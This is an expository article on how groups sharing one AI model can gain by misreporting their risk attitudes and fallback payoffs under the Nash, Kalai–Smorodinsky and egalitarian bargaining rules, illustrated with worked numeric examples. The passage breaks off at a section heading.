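# Strategic misreporting of preferences when groups bargain over how a shared AI behaves

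## What groups report and how three bargaining rules use it

Strategic misreporting of preferences means giving false information about what one wants in order to get a better result from a procedure that relies on that information. A voter who falsely ranks a strong rival last does it, and so does a job candidate who invents a competing offer. The same problem arises when several groups share an AI model but want it to behave differently. The groups might be countries, hospitals that buy an assistant together, or communities of users who share one company's product. Whoever decides how the model behaves knows only what the groups report.

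Discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human wishes) often speak of aligning a model with "the values of humanity". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that no such target exists at a useful level of detail, and treats alignment as a negotiation among parties whose values may conflict. According to *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), techniques for handling plural values usually stop short of a formal bargaining procedure. Economists have had such procedures since 1950, but they had employers, unions and trading nations in mind. Applying their work to a shared model requires some adaptation, and not every result carries over.

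Each group sends a report to a mediator, who could be the developer, a regulator or a program. The mediator then applies a bargaining rule, a formula that uses the payoffs the groups report for every feasible outcome and for no agreement to pick one outcome. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the same two steps, translating the problem into lists of utilities and then applying a bargaining solution. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator also runs the bargaining, and each party has a reason to take part because it suffers a penalty if the talks fail.

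*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that a bargaining rule can either predict the agreement rational negotiators will reach or tell an arbitrator what to recommend. A mediator for a shared model needs a rule for the second purpose. The founding paper, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), took the predictive view and assumed that each side has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". A mediator who works from reports lacks this knowledge, so groups can misreport their preferences.

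### What a report contains

In the one-setting example, two groups bargain over a single setting x for an assistant, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The setting could be how readily the assistant answers medical questions. At 0 it always sends people to a doctor, and at 1 it always answers directly. Group A wants 1 and group B wants 0.

To bargain over x, each group needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the group prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. Nash borrowed the idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and listed the assumptions under which such numbers exist, for instance that a person can compare any two prospects and does so consistently. Suppose B's utility is 1 − x and A's is √x. A fair coin toss between settings 0 and 1 is worth 0.5 to B, the same as a certain setting of 0.5, so B is neutral about risk. The toss is also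 worth 0.5 to A, but A gets the same utility from a certain setting of 0.25, so A would accept that setting to avoid a gamble that averages 0.5. The bend in A's utility curve represents this dislike of risk. It doesn't affect how A ranks the settings themselves, because A would prefer higher settings with or without it.

Utility numbers, much like temperatures, have no natural zero or unit. Nash points out that if u describes a group's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. One of the three bargaining rules nevertheless depends on the unit chosen.

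The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs, one per group, that the groups can reach through a policy on offer or a lottery over policies. For an AI model, a lottery could be one random draw before release, or an assistant that follows one policy in 60% of conversations and another in the rest. The second kind fits the theory only if each group values the mixture as the weighted average of its parts, which a group that objects to inconsistency would not do. In the one-setting example, lotteries add nothing useful, because the coin toss gives each group 0.5 while the fixed setting 0.25 gives A 0.5 and B 0.75.

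A group's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the groups don't reach an agreement. Kıbrıs notes that any one group can bring about disagreement by refusing, while every other outcome needs everybody's consent. With a shared model, disagreement could mean that the old version stays in service, that each group builds something weaker for itself, or that nobody gets an assistant. Garrido-Merchán (2026) remarks in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that designers of multi-agent systems have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit. The examples here set the disagreement payoff to 0 for both groups.

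The last quantity is a group's best payoff, the most it could get while every other group still gets at least its disagreement payoff. In the one-setting example both best payoffs are 1. But if B could get 0.5 by walking away, B would refuse any setting above 0.5, and A's best payoff would drop to √0.5, about 0.71. So one group's best payoff can depend on what another group reports.

### The three rules

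Group i's payoff is uᵢ, its disagreement payoff is dᵢ and its best payoff is bᵢ. Each rule selects from the feasible outcomes that give every group at least its disagreement payoff.

- Nash rule: maximize the product (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).
- Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: maximize the smallest of the fractions (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ).
- Egalitarian rule: maximize the smallest of the gains (uᵢ − dᵢ).

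Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that a fair bargain should meet, and showed that it is the only rule that meets them all. No feasible alternative may be better for every group. Groups in identical positions must get identical payoffs. The units used to measure a group's payoffs must not affect the outcome. Removing options other than the chosen one must not change the choice.

That final condition drew the most criticism, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it. Their substitute, in the form Kıbrıs gives, requires that a group not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other groups' best payoffs stay the same. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, supplied the theory behind the egalitarian rule, which gives up independence from units but guarantees that no group ever loses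 when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the best payoffs. This matters if the shared model will be replaced with a more capable one, because under the Nash rule a better model can leave some group worse off. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, make this point about prediction models that several populations share.

In the one-setting example with honest reports, the Nash rule maximizes √x · (1 − x). The slope is zero where 1 − x = 2x, so x = 1/3, which gives A 0.577 and B 0.667. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both disagreement payoffs are 0 and both best payoffs are 1, so each group's fraction equals its payoff. Equal fractions therefore mean √x = 1 − x, so x ≈ 0.382 and each group gets 0.618. The egalitarian rule leads to the same equation and the same setting. The product of payoffs differs little between the two settings, at 0.385 for x = 1/3 and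 0.382 for x ≈ 0.382.

Kıbrıs works through the same numbers as a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff. The rules differ in how they treat a bargaining advantage on one side, which here is B's indifference to risk. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash rule tends to react more strongly to such an advantage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is based on the idea that two parties who could each, hypothetically, have reached 1 deserve equal shares. The 2026 paper also cites some experimental evidence that people's own choices are closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky result.

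A small change to the example shows how a group's best possible payoff can affect the result. Suppose a law forbids every setting above 0.5. None of the three rules had picked such a setting. The Nash rule still picks 1/3, as its last condition requires, and the egalitarian rule stays at 0.382. But the law lowers A's best payoff to 0.71, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A a smaller gain, and its setting drops to about 0.268.

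In the other recurring case, the three-option example, groups A and B choose among A's favorite policy, B's favorite policy and a compromise, or a lottery over them, instead of a point on a sliding scale. A values its favorite at 1, the compromise at 0.6 and B's favorite at 0. B values the same three policies at 0, 0.6 and 1. The 0.6 means that A finds the compromise exactly as good as a 60% chance of its favorite and a 40% chance of B's. All three rules pick the compromise. The product of the two groups' payoffs is 0.36 for the compromise, against 0.25 for a coin toss between the favorites and 0.24 for an even mix of the compromise and either favorite. The other two rules pick the compromise because it gives the highest equal payoffs available and each group's best payoff is 1.

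Both examples have two groups, and some of the theory is simpler in that case. Han and colleagues explain that with more than two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula can produce ties, or an outcome that could be better for some group without being worse for the others, and that no rule satisfies all the original conditions. The usual fix is to raise the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

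### Units

The one-setting example hides an important difference between the rules because both utility functions run from 0 to 1. Kıbrıs gives a version that shows it. If both groups are risk-neutral, with utilities x and 1 − x, all three rules pick 0.5. Doubling B's utility to 2(1 − x) leaves B's preferences unchanged, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still pick 0.5. But the egalitarian rule moves to 2/3, in A's favor, because B now seems to gain two units for every unit A gives up, so a smaller concession from A is enough to equalize their gains.

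Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, divides bargaining theory into two camps. One, which includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, treats utilities as numbers without absolute meaning. The other, which includes the egalitarian rule, treats them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Garrido-Merchán solves the one-setting example as the division of a pie, with the roles swapped. His numbers are right, but he wrongly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as dependent on scale. The formula divides one gain by another in the same units, so the unit cancels. He also says the Nash rule can't reflect risk attitudes because it ignores scale. But scale and shape are separate parts of a report, and the rule picks 1/3 instead of 1/2 entirely because of the bend in A's curve.

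The units used to measure payoffs make a practical difference in machine learning. Han and colleagues treat populations that must share one prediction model as bargainers. A population's payoff is the accuracy it gets, its disagreement payoff is the accuracy of a crude baseline, and its best payoff is the accuracy of a model fitted to that population alone. In survey data from North Dakota, using age can improve income predictions roughly ten times more for non-white workers than for white workers. The egalitarian rule aims for equal absolute improvements, which would give white workers nearly all of their possible improvement but serve non-white workers poorly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky criterion gives each population 57% of its possible improvement.

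Anyone who applies these rules to a trained model has to check an assumption of bargaining theory, that the feasible set has no dents. Lotteries normally guarantee this. Han and colleagues prove that dents do no harm under certain conditions, chiefly that the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one). They leave open the case of very large, overparameterized models, such as large language models. Lotteries over finished policies avoid the difficulty, if the groups will accept them.

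### False reports

A mediator can measure prediction error without asking anyone, but it must learn preferences about an assistant's behavior mostly from the groups themselves. A group misreports when it sends the mediator false information about its preferences. The mediator uses the report to compute an outcome, but the group judges that outcome by its true utility function.

A rule is strategyproof if no group can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Some simple rules are strategyproof, such as always giving one named group its favorite or ignoring the reports, but none of the three bargaining rules is. If A reports x instead of √x while B reports honestly, all three rules pick 0.5, and A's true payoff rises from at most 0.618 to 0.707. Economists measure the possible gain with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a group can multiply its true payoff by misreporting.

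A group can falsify several parts of its report, and the rules do not all depend on the same ones.

| Part of the report | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude (the bend of the utility function) | yes | yes | yes |
| Disagreement payoff | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale (the unit of the numbers) | no | no | yes |
| Best payoff | only through lotteries | yes, directly | only through lotteries |
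| Value of a compromise | yes | yes | yes |
| Preference labels | through the utilities estimated from them | same | same |

"Only through lotteries" means that the formula has no term for the best payoff, but a higher number for a group's favorite raises the value of every lottery that includes it. The value of a compromise is closely related to risk attitude. With three options, the single number 0.6 takes the place of a utility curve. Preference labels record which of two AI responses a person prefers. Developers use them to train models, and some training methods apply a bargaining rule to utilities estimated from them, so a false label can distort any of the other parts of a group's report.

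### Why a shared model differs from a shared pie

Nash's worked example is a barter in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, so each object ends up with one owner. A model's behavior is instead what economists call a public good. One group's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and every group that uses the model gets the same behavior.

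With two groups, choosing a shared setting between 0 and 1 works much like splitting a pie in which A gets x and B gets the rest. With more groups, the two problems differ. Suppose nine groups have B's preferences and one has A's. If the ten were splitting a pie, the Nash rule would give A 1/19 of it and each of the others 2/19. If they share one setting, the rule again picks x = 1/19, but each of the nine groups has a payoff of 18/19 because they all benefit from the same low setting. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules leave the shared setting at 0.382, however many groups want 0.

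Under the Nash rule, a side can gain power by registering as more than one group. If B alone faced A and could register as two groups, the setting would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 even if all reported utilities were true, so somebody has to decide who counts as a group before the bargaining begins.

In a barter, a successful lie also benefits the liar, but with a shared model, if one of the nine groups pulls the setting toward 0 with a false report, the other eight get the same benefit while reporting truthfully. A has no private share to fall back on.

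## Misreporting risk aversion

A group's attitude to risk is probably the easiest part of its report to falsify. Everybody may know that A wants a high setting and B a low one, but only A knows how much it would give up to avoid a gamble. When every possible agreement is certain and better than no agreement, a group gains by understating its aversion to risk rather than exaggerating it.

A told this kind of lie in the one-setting example. By reporting x instead of √x, A appeared indifferent to risk, and all three rules picked 1/2. A's true payoff was then 0.707, compared with 0.577 for honesty under the Nash rule and 0.618 under the other two. B's payoff fell to 0.5, from 0.667 under the Nash rule and 0.618 under the other two. If A had instead followed the guess and reported the fourth root of x, which describes a more risk-averse group, the Nash rule would have picked 0.2 and the other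 two about 0.28. A's true payoff would then have been 0.447 under the Nash rule and 0.525 under the other two, which is worse than honesty under every rule.

### Why the bolder report wins

The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two payoffs, which stops growing when a small step raises one payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the other. If A honestly reports √x, this happens at a setting of 1/3, where raising x by 0.01 raises √x by about 1.5% and lowers B's payoff of 1 − x by 1.5%. If A reports x instead, the same step raises A's reported payoff by 3%, so the product keeps growing until the setting reaches 1/2, where a step of 0.01 changes each payoff by 2%. The step adds a smaller percentage to √x because at 1/3, √x is already more than half of its maximum, while x is only a third of its own.

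The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares payoff levels instead of percentage changes. With honest reports, it chooses a setting of 0.382, where each group gets 61.8% of its best payoff. If A reports x, its reported payoff at that setting is only 38.2% of its best, so the rule raises the setting until the two groups' reported percentages match. The egalitarian rule does the same here because both utility scales run from 0 to 1.

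Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, B ends up with more when its opponent A is replaced by a more risk-averse party that ranks the outcomes in the same way. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the two theorems in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. The theorems compare two real opponents, but a mediator sees only reports, so A can pose as a less risk-averse version of itself. A then gets the setting that the less risk-averse party would have got, and prefers it because both rank the settings in the same way. The proof requires that rescaling either side's utilities leave the outcome unchanged, so it doesn't cover the egalitarian rule. However, according to Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, almost all bargaining rules favor the opponents of a more risk-averse player.

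Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that Nielsen extended the finding to any number of parties in 1984. The finding needs some care when the parties share one setting. A cautious party leaves more for everyone else when people split a pie, but with a shared setting its caution helps the groups that want the opposite and hurts its own allies. Against nine risk-neutral groups that want 0, A's lie raises the Nash setting from 1/19 to 1/10, so it still benefits A. If the nine are instead cautious, each with utility √(1 − x), the honest Nash setting is 1/10. If one of them then claims to be risk-neutral, the setting falls to 1/11 and all nine gain.

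### The best lie under the Nash rule

Under two assumptions, a group does best to understate its risk aversion as far as the mediator allows, whatever the other groups report. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The first assumption is that everybody knows how each group ranks the outcomes. The second is that the mediator accepts only concave utility functions, which are curves that bend downward or run straight and describe a group that dislikes risk or is indifferent to it.

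In Nash bargaining, a bargainer's best report is the least concave utility function that fits their known ranking of outcomes. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed this for the division of a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, and Kannai (1977) showed it for several goods in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*. With a single good, the function is a straight line.

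The one-setting example shows why. Let v be any concave curve starting at 0 that A might report. Because the curve never gets steeper as it rises, its slope at a setting x can't exceed its average slope up to that point, v(x)/x. So the percentage gain from a small step, v′(x)/v(x), is at most 1/x, and the straight line reaches that limit at every setting. No other curve can push the Nash setting higher, whatever B reports and however cautious A really is. The same lie is also best under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in this example, because no concave curve from 0 to 1 falls below the straight line.

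The most risk-averse groups gain the most by understating their risk aversion. Gómez (2003) notes in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that a party close to risk neutrality has little room to manipulate its report, so the procedure favors the more cautious side. In his example, two people divide a bundle of two goods. The more cautious one gets a third of everything under honest reports and half after lying, while the other is already at the risk-neutral limit and still reports truthfully. B is also at that limit in the one-setting example. It could respond to A's misreport only if the mediator accepted utility curves that bend upward, and then there would no longer be a dominant strategy.

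Both assumptions are less likely to hold for an AI model than for a set of goods. A group's ranking may be public knowledge when the dispute is about a single setting, but a model has many behaviors, and outsiders may not know which ones the group cares about most. When rankings are private, groups can misreport them too, and Kıbrıs explains that no dominant strategy then exists.

Concavity also depends on the scale. Everyone agrees on what an equal step is for money, but somebody has to decide what it is for an assistant's readiness to answer medical questions. If the mediator numbered the settings by x² instead of x, the straight-line report for A would be x², and the Nash rule would pick x = 2/3 against a report of 1 − x from B. B's honest report would be convex on the new scale, so the mediator would have to reject it. A choice among a few finished policies has no scale, and Kannai (2005),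 in *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets*, calls the idea of a least concave function problematic for finite sets.

### Fear of breakdown

It is odd that attitudes to risk matter when the outcome is a fixed setting and nobody gambles. Volij and Winter raise this objection in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002), against what they call one of the most quoted results in the field. Roth had answered in 1985 that each bargainer faces "strategic risk", the chance that the talks fail because of something the other side does. Volij and Winter reply that the model does not include this chance.

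Rausser and Simon show that under the Nash rule, a party is weakened by its aversion to gambles over outcomes worse than the one it would otherwise get, especially gambles that include a breakdown. Aversion to gambles among good outcomes has no such effect. They also show that for any bargainer, one can construct another who is more cautious about every gamble except those that risk breakdown or something nearly as bad, yet who does better against every opponent.

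A can tell the truth about nearly everything and still gain. For example, A could keep the shape of √x for all settings from 0.16 to 1 and replace only the part below 0.16 with a straight line. (After rescaling, the upper part is (√x − 0.2)/0.8.) Every answer A gives about gambles among settings of 0.16 or more is then honest. But the false curve also implies that A would need a guaranteed setting of at least 0.36 to give up a fifty-fifty gamble between 0 and 1, when it would really accept 0.25. This moves the Nash setting from 0.333 to 0.42 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky setting from 0.382 to 0.43. A mediator who tests groups only with gambles among sensible policies, here settings of 0.16 or more, would never detect the misreport.

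The effect of a lie also depends on the theory of risk used to model preferences. Volij and Winter redo the analysis with a theory by Yaari, in which a person's attitude to risk affects how they weigh probabilities but not how they value a sure amount of money. When both parties are risk-averse, the Nash outcome then doesn't depend on how risk-averse either one is, so lying about the degree would gain nothing. When both are risk-loving, a party that becomes more risk-loving does worse. A mediator could in principle elicit preferences in Yaari's way, but it would need a scale on which equal steps have equal value, as they do with money in that theory.

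The incentives can also change when the groups bargain without a formula. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) proposes a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises both its share and the chance of a breakdown. The more cautious side gets less, as under the Nash rule. But Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies two parties who start with incompatible demands and wait for each other to concede, and there bolder types can benefit from appearing more cautious than they are. This reason for feigning caution disappears if a mediator applies a fixed rule to written reports, because neither side then waits for the other to concede.

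### When it pays to feign caution

So far no group has taken a risk by agreeing. Suppose that instead of a sliding scale, the groups have only two finished models, one built to A's wishes and one to B's. They can agree to a single random draw that picks A's model with probability p. Each group values its own model at 1 and the other's at 0. If the talks fail, A keeps an older assistant that it values at d, between 0 and 1. B has no older assistant and values having none at 0, so B gets 1 − p from a deal and 0 without one.

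The Nash product is (p − d)(1 − p), which is largest at p = (1 + d)/2, halfway between d and 1. The egalitarian rule gives the same p by equalizing the gains p − d and 1 − p. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does too, because both groups have the same largest possible gain, 1 − d.

Suppose d is really 0.4, meaning A values the old assistant as much as a 40% chance of getting its own model. If A reports this honestly, p = 0.7. A more cautious group with the same ranking would have a higher d, because it would need better odds to give up a safe option. If A poses as such a group and claims d = 0.6, p rises to 0.8, A's true payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and B's falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If A instead claimed to be less cautious, with d = 0.2, p would fall to 0.6.

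Roth and Rothblum (1982) identified this exception in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. When a deal is a lottery that might leave a player worse off than no deal, a cautious player will agree only on better terms. In the example, lying about risk and inflating the disagreement payoff both mean reporting the same false number.

A lottery alone isn't enough to reverse the direction of the incentive, though. If the draw is still random but the old assistant is now the worst outcome for A, at 0, and A values B's model at 0.4, the Nash rule gives A's model a probability of 1/6. If A claims to value B's model at 0.2, as a less risk-averse group would, that probability rises to 3/8 and A's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Under the other two rules, the probability rises from 0.375 to 0.444.

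Misreporting can go in either direction because caution raises the number a group assigns to any outcome between its best and its worst. A higher number makes the group look easy to satisfy if the deal might deliver that outcome, and hard to win over if that outcome is no agreement. A group whose outcomes have only two levels, like B in both versions of the draw, has no outcome in between and so no attitude to risk to misreport.

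The outcome of failed talks can also be a gamble. In the single-setting example, suppose that if the talks fail, A will build its own assistant, which has an even chance of being worthless to A or as good as a setting of 0.5, while B still gets 0. With honest reports, the Nash rule picks 1/2. If A claims to be risk-neutral, the setting rises to 5/8, because the claim both straightens A's reported utility curve and makes the mediator value A's gamble more highly.

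*Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, separates two effects of a party's risk aversion when the bargaining is over money. A party that becomes more cautious loses bargaining power, which helps its opponent. Its caution also changes the surplus, which is the value of a deal minus the value of walking away, with every gamble converted into the sure amount that is worth the same. If walking away is risky, more caution lowers its value, so the surplus grows and the opponent gains further. If the deal is risky, more caution shrinks the surplus, and the opponent loses if it shrinks enough. The model lets the parties split every possible total as they like. An assistant's behavior can't be split that way, so the direction of the two effects is a better guide here than their size.

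People who bargain face to face seem to behave as the theory predicts, both when risk aversion should be a handicap and when it should not. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) found in three experiments that risk aversion was a handicap except where an agreement could turn out worse than disagreement. They add that the effects may be smaller than those of focal points, which are outcomes, such as an even split, that stand out to both sides. Focal points play no role when a mediator computes the result from a formula, so a false report has its full effect.

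### Which case an AI policy choice falls under

We can predict how a group will misreport its risk aversion by comparing the worst outcome a deal might give it, such as losing a random draw or a training run that goes wrong, with no agreement. If the group prefers even that outcome to no agreement, it will probably understate its caution. If it prefers no agreement, exaggerating its caution can help it, and is more likely to when the deal is very risky and the fallback is safe. This test requires only the group's ranking of outcomes, which is easier to check than utility numbers.

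When groups bargain over a fixed policy that the developer can reliably deliver, a group has reason to understate its risk aversion, because none of the three rules picks a policy that some group likes less than no agreement. A random draw between finished models has to be checked separately for each group, since it could produce a model that the group likes less than no agreement. A hospital that already has a decent assistant in service may have reason to exaggerate its risk aversion, while a clinic without one has no reason to do so over the same draw. An assistant that mixes policies across conversations also counts as a lottery if the groups value it as one.

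Training is the less obvious source of risk. Groups that agree on a fixed setting rather than a lottery still face a gamble, because the trained model may not behave as agreed. If a failed run could leave a group with something worse than the old version, that group has a motive to overstate its caution. The developer can remove this motive by promising to restore the old version after a failure. If the chance of failure is the same at every setting, it then reduces every group's expected gains in the same proportion. The three rules therefore pick the same settings as they would without that risk, and groups again benefit from understating their caution.

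## Inflating the disagreement payoff

Group A has already lied about its disagreement payoff by overstating the value of its old assistant to get better odds in the random draw. The same lie works when the outcome is a fixed setting instead of a draw.

Under all the major bargaining rules, when a player's disagreement payoff rises, the outcome either moves in that player's favor or stays the same. Van Damme and Lang (2022) make this point in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* and credit it to a 1987 paper by Thomson. They note that the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* relies on the same idea in its advice to improve one's best alternative to a deal.

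### One group against four

Suppose five groups must choose a single setting x. Group A wants 1 and has utility x. The other four want 0 and have utility 1 − x. If they don't agree, nobody gets an assistant and every group's true payoff is 0. The other four report this honestly, but A claims a disagreement payoff of D.

The Nash rule then maximizes (x − D)(1 − x)⁴, which peaks where 1 − x = 4(x − D), so x = (1 + 4D)/5. This equals D + (1 − D)/5, so A gets the disagreement payoff it claims plus a fifth of what is left.

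The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give A its claim plus half of what is left, so x = (1 + D)/2. The egalitarian rule sets A's gain, x − D, equal to the others' gain, 1 − x. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does the same because A's claim rules out settings below D, which lowers the other four groups' best payoffs and makes every group's largest possible gain 1 − D.

| A's claim D | Nash setting | Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian setting |
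|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A's true payoff equals the setting, so claiming a disagreement payoff of 0.5 triples A's true payoff under the Nash rule and raises it by half under the other two. If A is the only one of n groups that wants 1 and it claims a disagreement payoff of D, the Nash setting is (1 + (n − 1)D)/n, compared with 1/n for an honest report. The lie therefore multiplies A's payoff by 1 + (n − 1)D, which approaches n as D approaches 1. Under the other two rules the factor is 1 + D, so it never exceeds 2. Economists have proved an incentive ratio of 2 for the Nash rule, meaning that a group can at most double its payoff by lying, but they assume that groups don't report their disagreement payoffs.

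The Nash rule is so vulnerable here because it gives an honest A so little. When everyone is honest, the four opponents hold the setting down to 0.2, and a large claim by A cancels their advantage in numbers. An opponent gains much less from the same lie. If one of the four claims 0.5 while everyone else is honest, the Nash setting falls only from 0.2 to about 0.155, and the liar's payoff rises from 0.8 to about 0.845. Under the other two rules, the opponent's claim lowers the setting from 0.5 to 0.25, the same distance that A's claim of 0.5 would raise it.

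### When claims collide

A's lie is safe only while none of the four groups on the other side claims a high disagreement payoff. If A claims 0.9, it appears to reject every setting below 0.9. If one of the four claims 0.2, it appears to reject every setting above 0.8. No setting satisfies both, so the mediator has to declare that there is no deal, and the three groups that reported honestly lose their assistant as well. A deal is possible only if A's claim and the highest claim among the four add up to 1 or less. The deal would fail in the same way if the second group really had a fallback worth 0.2.

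With two groups, this is close to the demand game that Nash introduced in 1953. As Kıbrıs describes it, both players name the payoff they want at the same time. If both demands can be met, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both risk ending up with their disagreement payoffs.

Suppose A faces a single risk-neutral opponent, B, and the two claim disagreement payoffs of D and E respectively. All three rules then pick x = (1 + D − E)/2. Claims of 0.7 and 0.3 lead to a setting of 0.7, so each group gets exactly what it claimed, as in the demand game. Neither group can do better by changing its claim alone, because a higher claim ends the deal and a lower one reduces its payoff. Any other pair of claims that adds up to 1, such as 0.4 and 0.6, is just as stable. Claims of 1 and 1 produce no deal, but they are also stable because neither group can gain by lowering its claim alone.

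Nash dealt with these many possible outcomes by making failure uncertain. Incompatible demands lead to disagreement only with probability p, and otherwise the players get what they demanded. As p approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the outcome of the Nash rule, which is an even split here. A mediator can't copy this literally, because no setting of the AI gives both 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B. But groups that are unsure of each other's real fallbacks face a similar doubt about how much they can safely claim.

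The risk of ending up with no deal can also keep such claims honest. If every claim led to a deal, a group would make whichever claim brought it the most, whatever its true fallback was. Van Damme and Lang prove a theorem to this effect for two players who know everything about each other except how bad disagreement would be, and who both know that some agreement beats it. Suppose a procedure gives each player a reason to be truthful and always reaches an efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If the players' fallbacks are statistically independent, a player's expected payoff under that procedure can't depend on its disagreement payoff. This also holds for more than two players. With two, it holds even for correlated fallbacks if the best available payoff pairs lie on a straight line, as they do for x and 1 − x, and no combination of possible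 fallbacks is ruled out.

In their example, two players bargain over a dollar that can't be divided, and each gets 25 cents if the talks fail. Under complete information, the standard rules hold a lottery for the dollar and give the more risk-averse player better odds, because losing the lottery is worse than having no deal. But if risk attitudes are private, and both players are known to prefer a coin toss to 25 cents, any procedure that treats them alike and always reaches an efficient deal must toss a coin. A mediator who can't verify fallbacks must therefore either ignore what groups claim about them or accept that some talks will fail.

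Talks can also fail when nobody misreports. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and a single "no" vote left every group with its fallback. Two of the four plans would have benefited every group, but the proposer offered one of them in only 6 of 60 cases. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, it offered one of them in 31 of 60. The representatives approved all 37 of these offers, and each voted against any offer that would have lowered its own group's payoff. The vetoes worked as intended, and the talks failed because of the proposer's choice of offers. A mediator who applies a formula to every feasible outcome avoids that failure, but still depends on the fallbacks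 that the groups report.

### Bluffs and real alternatives

A can exaggerate its fallback without spending anything, but doing so doesn't change what A would do if someone tested the claim. Suppose the mediator rejected A's claim of 0.5 and put a setting of 0.3 to a final vote. A would do better to accept, because its true fallback is 0. A group with a real alternative would do better to refuse any setting worth less to it than that alternative, and groups can invest in developing such alternatives.

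If A builds its own assistant, worth 0.5 to it, the shared setting rises from 0.2 to 0.6 under the Nash rule. A would therefore give up as much as 0.4 in utility to build an assistant it will never use, and each of the other four groups loses 0.4. Under the other two rules, A would give up as much as 0.25. A mediator who checks every claim can stop the lying, but groups will still have a reason to spend money on alternatives just to strengthen their position.

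In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) studied this kind of waste with a model in which two parties dispute some land and each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. Guns raise a party's chance of winning a fight, and so its expected payoff if bargaining fails, but they leave fewer workers to produce goods. Once both have armed, they divide the land by a bargaining rule instead of fighting.

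If the parties are identical, they arm most under the egalitarian rule, less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and least under equal sacrifice, which makes both sides fall equally far short of their best payoffs. Each party ends up with half the land in every case, so the extra guns gain them nothing, and both are best off under equal sacrifice. The more directly a rule uses the disagreement payoffs, the more the parties arm. The egalitarian rule starts from these payoffs, while under equal sacrifice they matter only because one side's fallback limits the other side's best payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses both the disagreement payoffs and the best payoffs. Anbarci and colleagues studied the Nash rule only in simulations, where it behaved most like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Their ranking can fail when the parties are very different, because no single rule may then be best for both.

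A false claim in a two-group example produces the same order. Let A's utility be √x and B's √(1 − x), so that honest reports lead to a setting of 0.5 under all four rules. If A claims a disagreement payoff of 0.5, its utility at a setting of 0.25, the setting rises to 0.59 under equal sacrifice, 0.68 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, 0.71 under the Nash rule and 0.83 under the egalitarian rule. With straight-line utilities, all four rules would choose 0.75. The ranking therefore depends on the curvature of the utilities. It also depends on the number of groups, since A's claim moved the setting most under the Nash rule in the five-group example.

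Trade between the parties can also change the comparison. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which extends the 2002 model, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. But if the gains from trade are large, the equal sacrifice rule, the egalitarian rule, or both can support peace without any arming.

A group can also improve its position by making disagreement worse for others. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the resulting "threat game", in which each player chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the Nash rule then determines the payoffs from those choices. With two risk-neutral groups, A and B, whose fallback payoffs are D and E, the setting is (1 + D − E)/2, so cutting B's fallback by 0.2 helps A as much as raising its own by 0.2. A hospital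 might, for example, threaten to withdraw training data that the others would need to build a replacement.

### How far people respond to a better fallback

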